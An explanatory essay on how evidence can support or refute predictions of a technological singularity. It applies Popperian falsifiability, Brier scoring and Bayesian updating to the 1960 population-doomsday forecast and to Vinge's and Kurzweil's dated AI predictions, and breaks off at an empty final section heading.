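# Whether evidence can support or refute predictions of a technological singularity

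## What a singularity forecast claims and how evidence can bear on it

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technical progress becomes so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. In most versions of the idea, people build machines that can improve machines, and change then outpaces human planning. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. Its use for human history goes back at least to the 1950s and the mathematician John von Neumann. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with von Neumann, his colleague, about accelerating technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

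Vinge, a science-fiction writer, narrowed the term to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted 2045, and others have given no date. Here, a "singularity forecast" is any claim, dated or not, that technological progress will accelerate beyond ordinary prediction. Supporters tend to treat such forecasts as extrapolation from data, while critics often treat them as a secular faith. Deciding which description fits requires knowing exactly what the forecaster claims and what events could prove the claim wrong.

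### Three claims that share the name

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of machine superintelligence, complained that people were conflating three separate ideas. He stated a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim" for each.

The idea of accelerating change covers the longest span of history. Its advocates argue that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. They therefore expect more change in the next forty years than in the last forty. Advocates of the strong version, including Kurzweil, add that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The evidence for or against this consists of long-run measurements, such as computing speeds and prices.

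Vinge's own idea is that prediction has a limit. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and once something smarter does the inventing, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky named this the event horizon. In its strong version, the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. He illustrated this version with chess. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win, so the strong version is a stronger claim than the example supports. It is also hard to test in advance, because the direct evidence for it would be a general failure of forecasts after superhuman intelligence arrives. Even that evidence would be ambiguous, since forecasts fail for many other reasons.

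An intelligence explosion is a proposed mechanism for a rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which each generation of AI helps design a better one. The idea comes from the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that Vinge reprints, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some quotations of the passage omit this condition. Good expected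 the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess on what principles its successors would work.

The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine may still find each further improvement harder to make. Yudkowsky's strong version adds the condition that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each one triggers 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. At 1.1, the total grows without limit. Evidence about an intelligence explosion is therefore largely evidence about this average. The average may also differ between feedback loops. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better AI software alone from one that also needs better chip technology,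 and from one that needs faster chip production as well.

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observed, but the strong claims contradict one another. Extending the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it assumes we can know what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because machine designers would work at the speed of transistors and the old trend would break. If the chip trend continued unchanged for decades after superhuman AI arrived, it would vindicate accelerating change and refute Yudkowsky's version of the explosion, so an observation cannot support "the singularity" in general.

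### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the evidence in this field consists of growth curves, and two kinds are easy to confuse. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays fixed. Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises in proportion to the quantity's size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If two quantities start at 1 and each first doubles in ten years, the exponential one reaches 4 after twenty years, while the hyperbolic one grows without limit as the twentieth year ends.

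| Size | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |

The hyperbolic doublings take 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on, and their total stays below 20 years however many there are. The formula for the curve is 20 / (20 − t), where t is the year, and it has no finite value at t = 20. Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by that date. The exponential curve has no such date, because it grows by the same 7 percent or so every year.

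A finite-time singularity requires the doubling time itself to shrink, so steady doubling is not evidence of one. The difference is hard to see early because the two curves in the table stay within about 6 percent of each other over the first ten years, and ordinary measurement error can easily hide a gap that small.

### What an observation can refute

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934), Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Whether evidence can prove or refute a claim depends largely on the claim's logical form. Finding one white raven would prove "There are white ravens", but nobody can refute that claim, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. The same white raven would refute "All ravens are black", which no number of black ravens can prove.

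The claim that a singularity will happen some day sets no date, so like the claim about white ravens, it can be verified but not refuted. A singularity would verify it, but if none has come by 2100, or even by 3000, one could still come later. A single singularity would refute the opposite claim, that none will ever happen, but no number of years without one can establish it.

Popper argued that a prediction can be impossible to refute because it has no time limit. For example, no one can refute the claim that every toss of heads will eventually be followed by tails, because tails could always come later, but a single toss can refute the claim that tails will come next. Similarly, a forecast of a singularity by the end of 2045 can be refuted on 1 January 2046 if none has occurred.

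Evidence can refute a singularity forecast only if the forecaster has defined what counts as a singularity. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, who described the singularity as the time when technological development will be fastest. Unless technology accelerates forever, its development must be fastest at some point, so a forecast using this definition is almost impossible to get wrong. Such a forecast is close to Popper's example of an empty statement, "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow".

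An undated claim can still become testable if it belongs to a theory that makes more specific predictions. Popper's example was the claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists. Chemists searched for this element, hafnium, without success until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. A singularity forecaster can similarly predict what will happen in the years beforehand, for instance that AI systems will take over a growing share of AI research and that the research will then speed up. If the share grows but the research does not speed up, that is evidence against the theory, even if the theory gives no date for the singularity.

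Good's own record shows how dates and arguments come apart. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research, traced Good's forecasts to their sources:

- In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.
- In 1962 he put the explosive development of science by machines at 1978.
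- In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.
- In 1970 he gave a date of about 1994, ten years either way.

All of these dates have passed. That does not refute the 1965 argument that if people build an ultraintelligent machine, an explosion will follow. Only building such a machine and seeing no explosion could refute it.

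### Scoring a probability

Good's forecast is also hard to test because he called the event only "more probable than not," so the uneventful end of the century did not contradict him. Popper argued that no observation can logically contradict a statement of probability. Even a long run of heads is compatible with a fair coin, which has a tiny chance of producing one. A physicist would still drop the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Popper explained this as a decision about method, to treat extremely improbable events as if the hypothesis ruled them out. That decision is easy to make after a thousand tosses, but it helps little with an event that can happen only once.

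Meteorologists, who issue probabilities every day, found a practical way round. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is in its usual form the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, averaged over all the forecasts a person has made:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If Good's phrase of 1965 meant 60 percent, his forecast scores 0.36, somewhat worse than a forecast of 50 percent. If it meant 90 percent, his forecast scores 0.81.

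Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), compared with 0.25 for saying 50 percent and 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

A single Brier score proves little. If a singularity arrives by 2045, a zealot who was certain of it will score a perfect 0, and a careful analyst who gave it a 30 percent chance will score 0.49, whatever their reasons were. It takes many questions to distinguish skill from luck, so a fair test requires singularity forecasters to commit in advance to predictions about many smaller events along the way.

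### How much an observation should change a credence

A Brier score arrives only after the outcome. Bayesian updating, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century minister and mathematician Thomas Bayes, is a rule for changing one's mind in the meantime. It starts from a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. It then needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds:

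new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone assigns a 10 percent probability to an intelligence explosion by 2045, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then learn of a finding that had a 60 percent chance of appearing if the explosion is coming and a 20 percent chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25 percent. A second person who started at 50 percent would move to 75 percent after the same finding. The two still disagree about how likely the explosion is, but they agree on how strongly the finding supports it, and further findings of the same kind would bring them closer together.

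People tend to leave out how probable the observation would be if the claim were *false*. A believer in the singularity expects computer chips to get faster every year, but so does a sceptic who foresees decades of ordinary progress. The ratio of the observation's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false is therefore close to 1, and faster chips should change hardly anyone's mind, even though they fit the forecast.

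Silence can be evidence as well. Let a person have held, before 2005, a credence of 50 percent that a singularity would come between the start of 2005 and the start of 2045, each year being equally likely, and otherwise never. By the start of 2026, 21 of the 40 years have passed without one. If the singularity was coming, the chance of seeing nothing so far was 19/40, or 0.475. If it was never coming, the chance was 1. The new credence is

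(0.5 × 0.475) / (0.5 × 0.475 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.32

or about 32 percent. Half the window has closed and the believer has lost rather more than a third of the original credence, which is a real loss and well short of a refutation. Oddly, the chance for each remaining year has gone *up*, from 1.25 percent to about 1.7 percent, because the probability that belonged to the empty years has to go somewhere. And vagueness is cheap. Had the same person spread the 50 percent over a century from 2005, the same quiet 21 years would have brought it down only to 44 percent.

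Popper would have objected to this procedure because he denied that successful tests make a theory even probable. He thought they showed only that it had not failed yet. This disagreement has few practical consequences for forecasts with dates. A refutation in Popper's sense is an observation that had no chance of occurring if the claim was true, so the likelihood ratio is zero and the credence falls to zero. The Bayesian rule also handles the more common observations that are only somewhat surprising. Its weakness is that someone has to supply the likelihoods, and two reasonable people may supply very different ones for an event without precedent.

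### When a forecast fails

A forecaster whose predicted date has passed without a singularity can nearly always rescue the theory. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper conceded that a theory's defenders can escape any refutation by adding an auxiliary hypothesis or quietly changing a definition. He proposed that scientists rule out such moves.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, thought this too strict, since scientists often rescue theories and are sometimes right to. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had computed from Newton's laws. They kept the laws, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, worked out where it must be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that spot. Astronomers later tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found the planet they proposed,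 which they named Vulcan.

Lakatos therefore judged a theory by its record over time, including its adjustments. He called a line of research progressive as long as its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating when its defenders only explain failures after the fact. A singularity forecaster may say that the hardware was weaker or the software harder than expected, and may well be right. But to count as progress, the amended theory must lead to a prediction that a rival would not make, and that prediction must succeed. Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his date from 1978 to about 1994, which by itself adds no such prediction. The standard also applies to sceptics. A critic who says machines will never perform some task, and then says once they perform it that the task never required intelligence, is also explaining away a failure. Lakatos set no time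 limit, however, and a degenerating line of research can recover, so his test can only judge the record so far.

### Evidence and conviction

Popper held that a scientific statement is objective if other people can test it. Even if he were utterly convinced of a statement and found every doubt absurd, he argued, science would have no reason to accept it. He considered the strength of his conviction a question for psychologists. On this view, evidence is an observation or calculation that others can repeat or inspect. Conviction is confidence that goes beyond the evidence a person can show to others, or that does not change when the evidence does.

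A convinced person may be right. Popper was inclined to think that scientific discovery is impossible without faith in speculative and sometimes hazy ideas, and he counted early speculations about atoms among those that had helped science. In a middle case that comes up often with AI, an engineer at an AI company has seen results that outsiders have not. Her confidence may rest on excellent evidence, but until she can show it, outsiders have only her word and her record of past predictions to go on.

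Evidence also cannot move a person who gives an intelligence explosion no chance at all, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Good was a Bayesian statistician, and according to Gizmodo he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data. Yudkowsky describes a lazier kind of denial in people who hear about the subject third-hand, learn none of the three claims, and dismiss it as "geek religion".

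Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely can still be open to evidence. If she gives it a 1 percent probability, an observation eleven times more probable if an explosion is coming than if it isn't would raise her estimate to 10 percent, and she is open to evidence if she can name such an observation. Someone at 99 percent should likewise be able to name an equally strong observation against an explosion, which would lower his estimate to 90 percent.

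## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois electrical engineering department published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. The paper used a hyperbolic curve, which approaches infinity at a specific date, to forecast that the human population would do so on the day in the title if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has now passed. The forecast concerned people rather than machines, but it rested on the idea that technology and the number of people using it increase each other, and later arguments about a technological singularity rely on a similar loop.

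### A hyperbola through 24 estimates

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers rise along an S-shaped curve and level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and form coalitions. If the coalition is strong enough, one can treat humanity as a single player in a game against nature. More people may then mean better protection and better ways of producing food, so a large population would grow at a faster percentage rate than a small one.

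To express this, the authors let the growth rate per person (births minus deaths) rise with the population *N*:

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where *t* is the year and *t₀* the year in which *N* becomes infinite. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and chose the constants that gave the smallest squared errors:

- *t₀* = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
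- *K* = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- *k* = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

Because *k* is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half the time remaining before *t₀*. The curve typically differed from the estimates by 7 percent.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presents its extrapolation as short. It calculates that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The 1960 forecast extended only 4 percent beyond its last data point. But the extrapolation is enormous when measured in doublings. According to the formula, population doubled almost five times between the time of Christ and 1960, from about 95 million to 2.8 billion. It would have to double almost five more times by 2024, and then infinitely many times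 in the remaining two years.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot knew that their formula could not be extended indefinitely into the past, because it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They were more confident about the future, and expected technology to keep pace with population for at least three more generations.

### How serious the date was

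The day follows from the arithmetic, since 0.87 of a year ends in mid-November, but a margin of error of 5.5 years either way makes the second decimal meaningless. The physicist Yakovenko points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that the thirteenth is also von Foerster's birthday and that the choice of day was a joke.

The article has other jokes. It predicts that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will "be squeezed to death", and proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady. Yet Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race", with "earnest and scholarly equations". Von Foerster and his co-authors also wanted to intensify the debate on population control. They calculated that a steady population would require about half the birth rate of 1960, or slightly more than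 two children per family. They kept defending the mathematics in *Science* until 1962, so the curve itself was a serious proposal.

### The record after 1960

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". One exchange, Robertson, Bond and colleagues' *Doomsday* (1961), ran to eleven pages, including the authors' reply. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), critics objected that the model did not fully account for practical limits on how quickly people can multiply.

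That objection was sound. Under the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until November 2026, which comes to 5 percent in 2007 and 14 percent in 2020. Even if nobody died, growth of 14 percent would require more than 140 births a year for every 1,000 people, and countries with very large families have had roughly 50. Anyone could therefore have used this argument in 1961 to show that the curve must fail before its date, but not how long before.

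The curve fit world population well for three decades. IBTimes UK reports that during the 1970s and 1980s the formula came closer to the truth than many demographers' projections. The mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target. Umpleby, who lists the exchange in *Papers on World Population*, answered in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983) develops a theory in which growth depends on the square of the population, much as in the 1960 equation.

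The table compares the formula with rounded population estimates. Those for 1960, 2000 and 2020 are United Nations figures. Those for 1974 and 1987 come from *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987). *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (Cohen, 1992) gives the UN's estimate for 1990, and Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) gives the estimate for 1997. The 2023 figure is the World Bank's, which Yakovenko uses.

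| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

World population fell below the forecast curve about halfway between the article's publication in 1960 and the forecast date in 2026. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had population ahead of the forecast in 1994, while IBTimes UK dates the lag from about 1993. Actual and predicted population were then so close that the date of the crossing depends on which population estimate is used. When Willms added data from 1960 to 2010, the data no longer supported the model. In 1997 Discover reported a study by the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues which found that world population would probably never double again,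 whereas the 1960 formula predicted that it would double in about fifteen years.

The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the population total did. The formula implied that the rate would rise from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 2.7 percent in 1990. The actual rate peaked at just over 2 percent in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 1.7 percent by 1990. Population was still "ahead of schedule" in 1987 only because fast growth in the 1960s had pushed it above the forecast, and slower growth was already narrowing the gap. The growth rate was therefore the better measure for telling hyperbolic growth from slowing growth, and it began to fall almost sixty years before the forecast date.

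### What the failure refutes

The unconditional forecast of an infinite population in 2026 is false. The statement under the article's title is harder to refute because it applies only if growth continued as before, which it did not. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The authors had said a steady population would need a cut of about that size, and they expected it to require deliberate control, such as taxes on large families. In most countries, couples chose smaller families without any such tax.

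The forecast's failure refutes the assumption behind its equation, at least for modern societies. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot assumed that the growth rate reflected the standard of living and that both would rise with population. Since the late 1960s, population has more than doubled and living standards have risen, but the growth rate has fallen by more than half.

The forecast also shows that a long, close fit guarantees little. The 24 estimates came from centuries in which more food nearly always meant more people, so they could not show what people would do once they could afford large families but did not want them. The fit also left the date less certain than the stated margin suggests. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who studied population data up to 2000, tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found a reasonable curve for each, with an exponent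 between 0.88 and 1.14.

### Whether only population left the curve

Those who still expect accelerating technology can answer that one link in the chain broke and the rest held. The economist Michael Kremer had set out the chain in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model makes two assumptions:

- Technology determines how many people the land can feed, and population rises to that limit. Population is then proportional to the level of technology.
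- Each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

Together they make the growth rate of population proportional to population, or dN/dt = gN² with *g* a constant, which is the 1960 equation with *k* equal to 1. Kremer also let population growth slow once incomes become high enough. This matched what demographers already knew, that the growth rate had begun to fall some twenty-five years earlier.

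The model did yield a new test, however. Rising seas after the last ice age cut groups of people off from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the most populous land masses should have advanced fastest, and Kremer found the expected order by about 1500: Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is better evidence for the mechanism than another curve fitted to world population totals. But there are only a handful of cases, their outcomes were already known, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals. Critics add that inventions clustered in particular places and periods, such as ancient Greece and Song China, while large populations elsewhere invented little.

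Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed what this means for the singularity in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), an essay he labelled "very speculative". He noted that the world economy had also doubled faster and faster for most of history, on a path that pointed to infinity in the early twenty-first century, until its growth rate levelled off around 1960. He argued that wealth used to produce more food, which supported more people and therefore more inventors. Industrial societies put more of their wealth into machines instead, and "tractors can't invent things". If AI systems can do research, money will buy researchers again and hyperbolic growth can resume, at least until something else runs short.

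Alexander dated the break in population to 1961, which is three decades too early for the head count and several years too early for the growth rate. His argument depends on the population slowdown having caused the economic slowdown, not on the exact year. Two curves that bend at roughly the same time are weak evidence of causation. The share of people who work as researchers has grown since 1960, as he acknowledged, and new ideas may have become harder to find.

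Alexander's version makes the kind of new prediction Lakatos asked for. If AI takes over research, the doubling time of the world economy should start to shrink again, whereas someone who expects ordinary growth would predict that it stays near its present length. Until AI takes over, technical progress should weaken as the populations of research-intensive countries stop growing. The amended theory has not yet passed a test, and neither prediction has a date or a size, so a believer could wait a long time for them to come true. Formal models of automated research make the first prediction more specific.

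### A new date of 2030

Yakovenko analyzed population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the last two thousand years. One curve fits the data until about 1700, and a much steeper one fits after that. The curves cross around 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Extended forward, the earlier curve becomes infinite in the year 3130. On this reconstruction, a forecast made in Elizabeth I's time would have missed the 2026 date by about 1,100 years, not 110. The break also conflicts with Alexander's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution did not interrupt the long trend, although Alexander was discussing output rather than population.

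The steeper curve becomes infinite in 2030, and Yakovenko takes this as confirmation of the 1960 pattern for the years from 1700 to 2000. That interpretation is generous, because his curve gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion. Growth must already have slowed considerably by then. The 1960 constants give a closer figure of 6.9 billion.

To describe the slowdown, Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with a curve that has a peak:

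N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here *C* is 263 billion and 32 is a number of years chosen to fit the data. Far from 2030, this number hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. Close to 2030, it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion and then falls. He argues that growth cannot keep speeding up once its characteristic time is as short as a human life.

Yakovenko's curve makes a new forecast that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, whereas the UN expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The 2030 forecast already looks doubtful, because the World Bank counted 8.06 billion people in 2023, and at the recent growth of about 70 million a year, population would pass 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The decline after the peak is even less plausible. The curve falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year. About 60 million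 people now die each year, and at that number of deaths, population could not fall that fast even if nobody had another child.

Yakovenko says the decline may come "a decade or two" late, and that such a delay would not alter his main findings. The peak could therefore come as late as 2050, and a population still growing in 2031 would not be evidence against his prediction.

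## Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 and Kurzweil's date of 2045

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil predicts a singularity in 2045, based on a more detailed argument about the price of computing. About four years remain in Vinge's window, and the dates of several of Kurzweil's intermediate predictions have passed.

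### What would count as failure for Vinge

Vinge's essay also contains an earlier deadline. In the abstract, he predicts that we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in March 2023, and in the main text he expects the creation itself in the same period. Hardly anyone claims that a mind superior to ours existed by then. A defender could reply that the means existed in 2023 but nobody had yet used them, though no one could check that claim until somebody used them successfully.

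He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human brain

The third route is the loosest, because Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. A generous reader could therefore have counted the forecast as fulfilled twelve years before its window opened. Vinge (2007) gives a stricter definition in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, describing creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". The forecast will have failed if no machine, network or enhanced person meets that standard by the end of 2030.

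Vinge qualified his prediction in two ways. He expressed a personal expectation without a probability, and in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing". He also called it the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, so a nuclear war in 2028 that prevented it would not count against his prediction. When friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010) answered that he still expected it between 2005 and 2030.

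Vinge also predicted that progress would become much faster once superhuman intelligence drove it. If such an intelligence appears in 2029 but research continues at its old pace, his prediction of a singularity will have been wrong even though the intelligence arrived within his window.

### The signs that should come first

Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs until they caused true technological unemployment. He also expected radical ideas to spread faster and the singularity to become a commonplace topic. He thought the time an idea took to enter the culture had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months.

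By late 2026, AI systems write software and draft legal documents, skilled work that only trained people could do in 1993, but mass unemployment has not followed. The singularity has become a commonplace topic, but ideas become popular for many reasons. Nobody has an agreed measure of how fast ideas spread, and Vinge joked about his own impression that they were spreading faster, saying he might just be losing his imagination with age.

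He also described what people would see if no singularity was coming. Engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. Clock speeds did level off. Intel sold a 3.2 gigahertz processor in 2003, and Apple's iMac Pro had the same clock speed in 2019. But heat caused this, and manufacturers kept increasing total performance by putting more processors on each chip.

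In 2007 Vinge gave a fuller list of symptoms of a failure he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Writing software would remain a job for human engineers. Large automation projects would collapse, buyers would lose interest in faster hardware that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would slow down. The opposite has happened on the main points. AI systems now do much of the programming at AI companies, and demand for advanced chips is very strong. This is good evidence against the particular failure Vinge feared but weaker evidence for a singularity, because useful AI that improves steadily for decades would produce the same programming tools and demand for chips.

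### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge based his dates "largely" on the steady improvement of hardware. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, tried to explain why that improvement happens and why it should continue. His argument runs as follows:

1. People use the tools of one stage to build the tools of the next, so technology improves exponentially.
2. A technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, so the growth rate itself rises.
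3. Each method eventually reaches its limits. Engineers then switch to a new one, and growth continues.
4. Computing eventually becomes so cheap that ordinary machines match the raw capacity of the brain.
5. Engineers find the right software, most likely by copying the brain's design. Machines reach human level and then pass it, because they can copy what they learn and run faster than neurons.

The third step explains why Kurzweil did not rely on Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between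 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

A small model lies behind the first two steps. Let *V* be computing power per dollar, *W* the knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the money people spend on computing:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

With constant spending, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate of *V* rises exponentially too. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The solution he prints has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, which does not follow from his equations, but the formula he fits to the data has the right form:

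calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve has no finite-time singularity, unlike the population curve of 1960. He says the growth rates "remain finite", so 2045 is a threshold he chose. In a 2005 book, he estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, about the capacity of all human brains together. Spending of roughly a trillion dollars a year would then add a billion times that capacity each year.

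The critique *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two best-known claims, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The table lists these with other dated claims, most of them from Kurzweil's 2001 essay.

| Claim | Due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
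| A supercomputer matches the brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2010 | Happened in 2013 |
| Moore's law ends | By 2019 | Chips still gain transistors, more slowly |
| Computers read and model what they have read | 2010s | Arguable; much better in the 2020s |
| $1,000 buys the brain's capacity | About 2023 | Missed |
| AI can do everything any human can | 2029 | Open |
| Tiny robots can scan a brain from inside | 2030 | Open; no such device exists |
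| Human intelligence multiplies a billionfold | 2045 | Open; no agreed unit |

The claim for 2029 has an unusually clear test. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Three judges will interview the machine and three people for two hours each, and the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. Passing would settle the bet, but the test covers only conversation, which is just part of what a human can do.

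### Computing per $1,000

Kurzweil's formula gives a 2025 figure of about 50,000 trillion calculations a second per $1,000. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at $1,999. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 105 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, or 3,352 trillion at the very low precision that some AI software uses.

That comes to 5 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per $1,000, about 1,000 times below the forecast, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations, about 30 times below it. The low-precision comparison is fairer to Kurzweil, because he assumed that computers after 2000 would do the simple sums of neural networks at a hundredth of the usual cost. He also used constant dollars, and correcting for inflation since 2001 closes a little under half of each gap. Even without that correction, his formula predicted the ordinary figure for around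 2016 and the low-precision figure for 2020, so the hardware was between five and nine years late.

The growth rate is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than the delay. By his formula, the time for computing power per dollar to double should have fallen below eleven months by 2025. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, found a doubling time of about two and a half years among 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021. Computing kept getting cheaper, but the acceleration that distinguishes Kurzweil's curve from an ordinary exponential did not continue. If prices kept falling at that pace from the most favourable 2025 figure, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations a second until after 2110.

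That undermines the arithmetic behind 2045 more than the forecast for 2029. AI companies run their systems in data centres with many thousands of processors, and better software can get more out of the same machine, so a human-level AI could easily appear before anyone can run it on a $1,000 computer.

Critics have sometimes overstated how far computing fell short of Kurzweil's predictions. A blog post, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), found that computing power was about 1,000 times lower than he had predicted for that year, but its example was an Apple desktop costing over $10,000. A graphics card costing about $1,200 was already faster than that desktop.

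### The gradings of his shorter-range predictions

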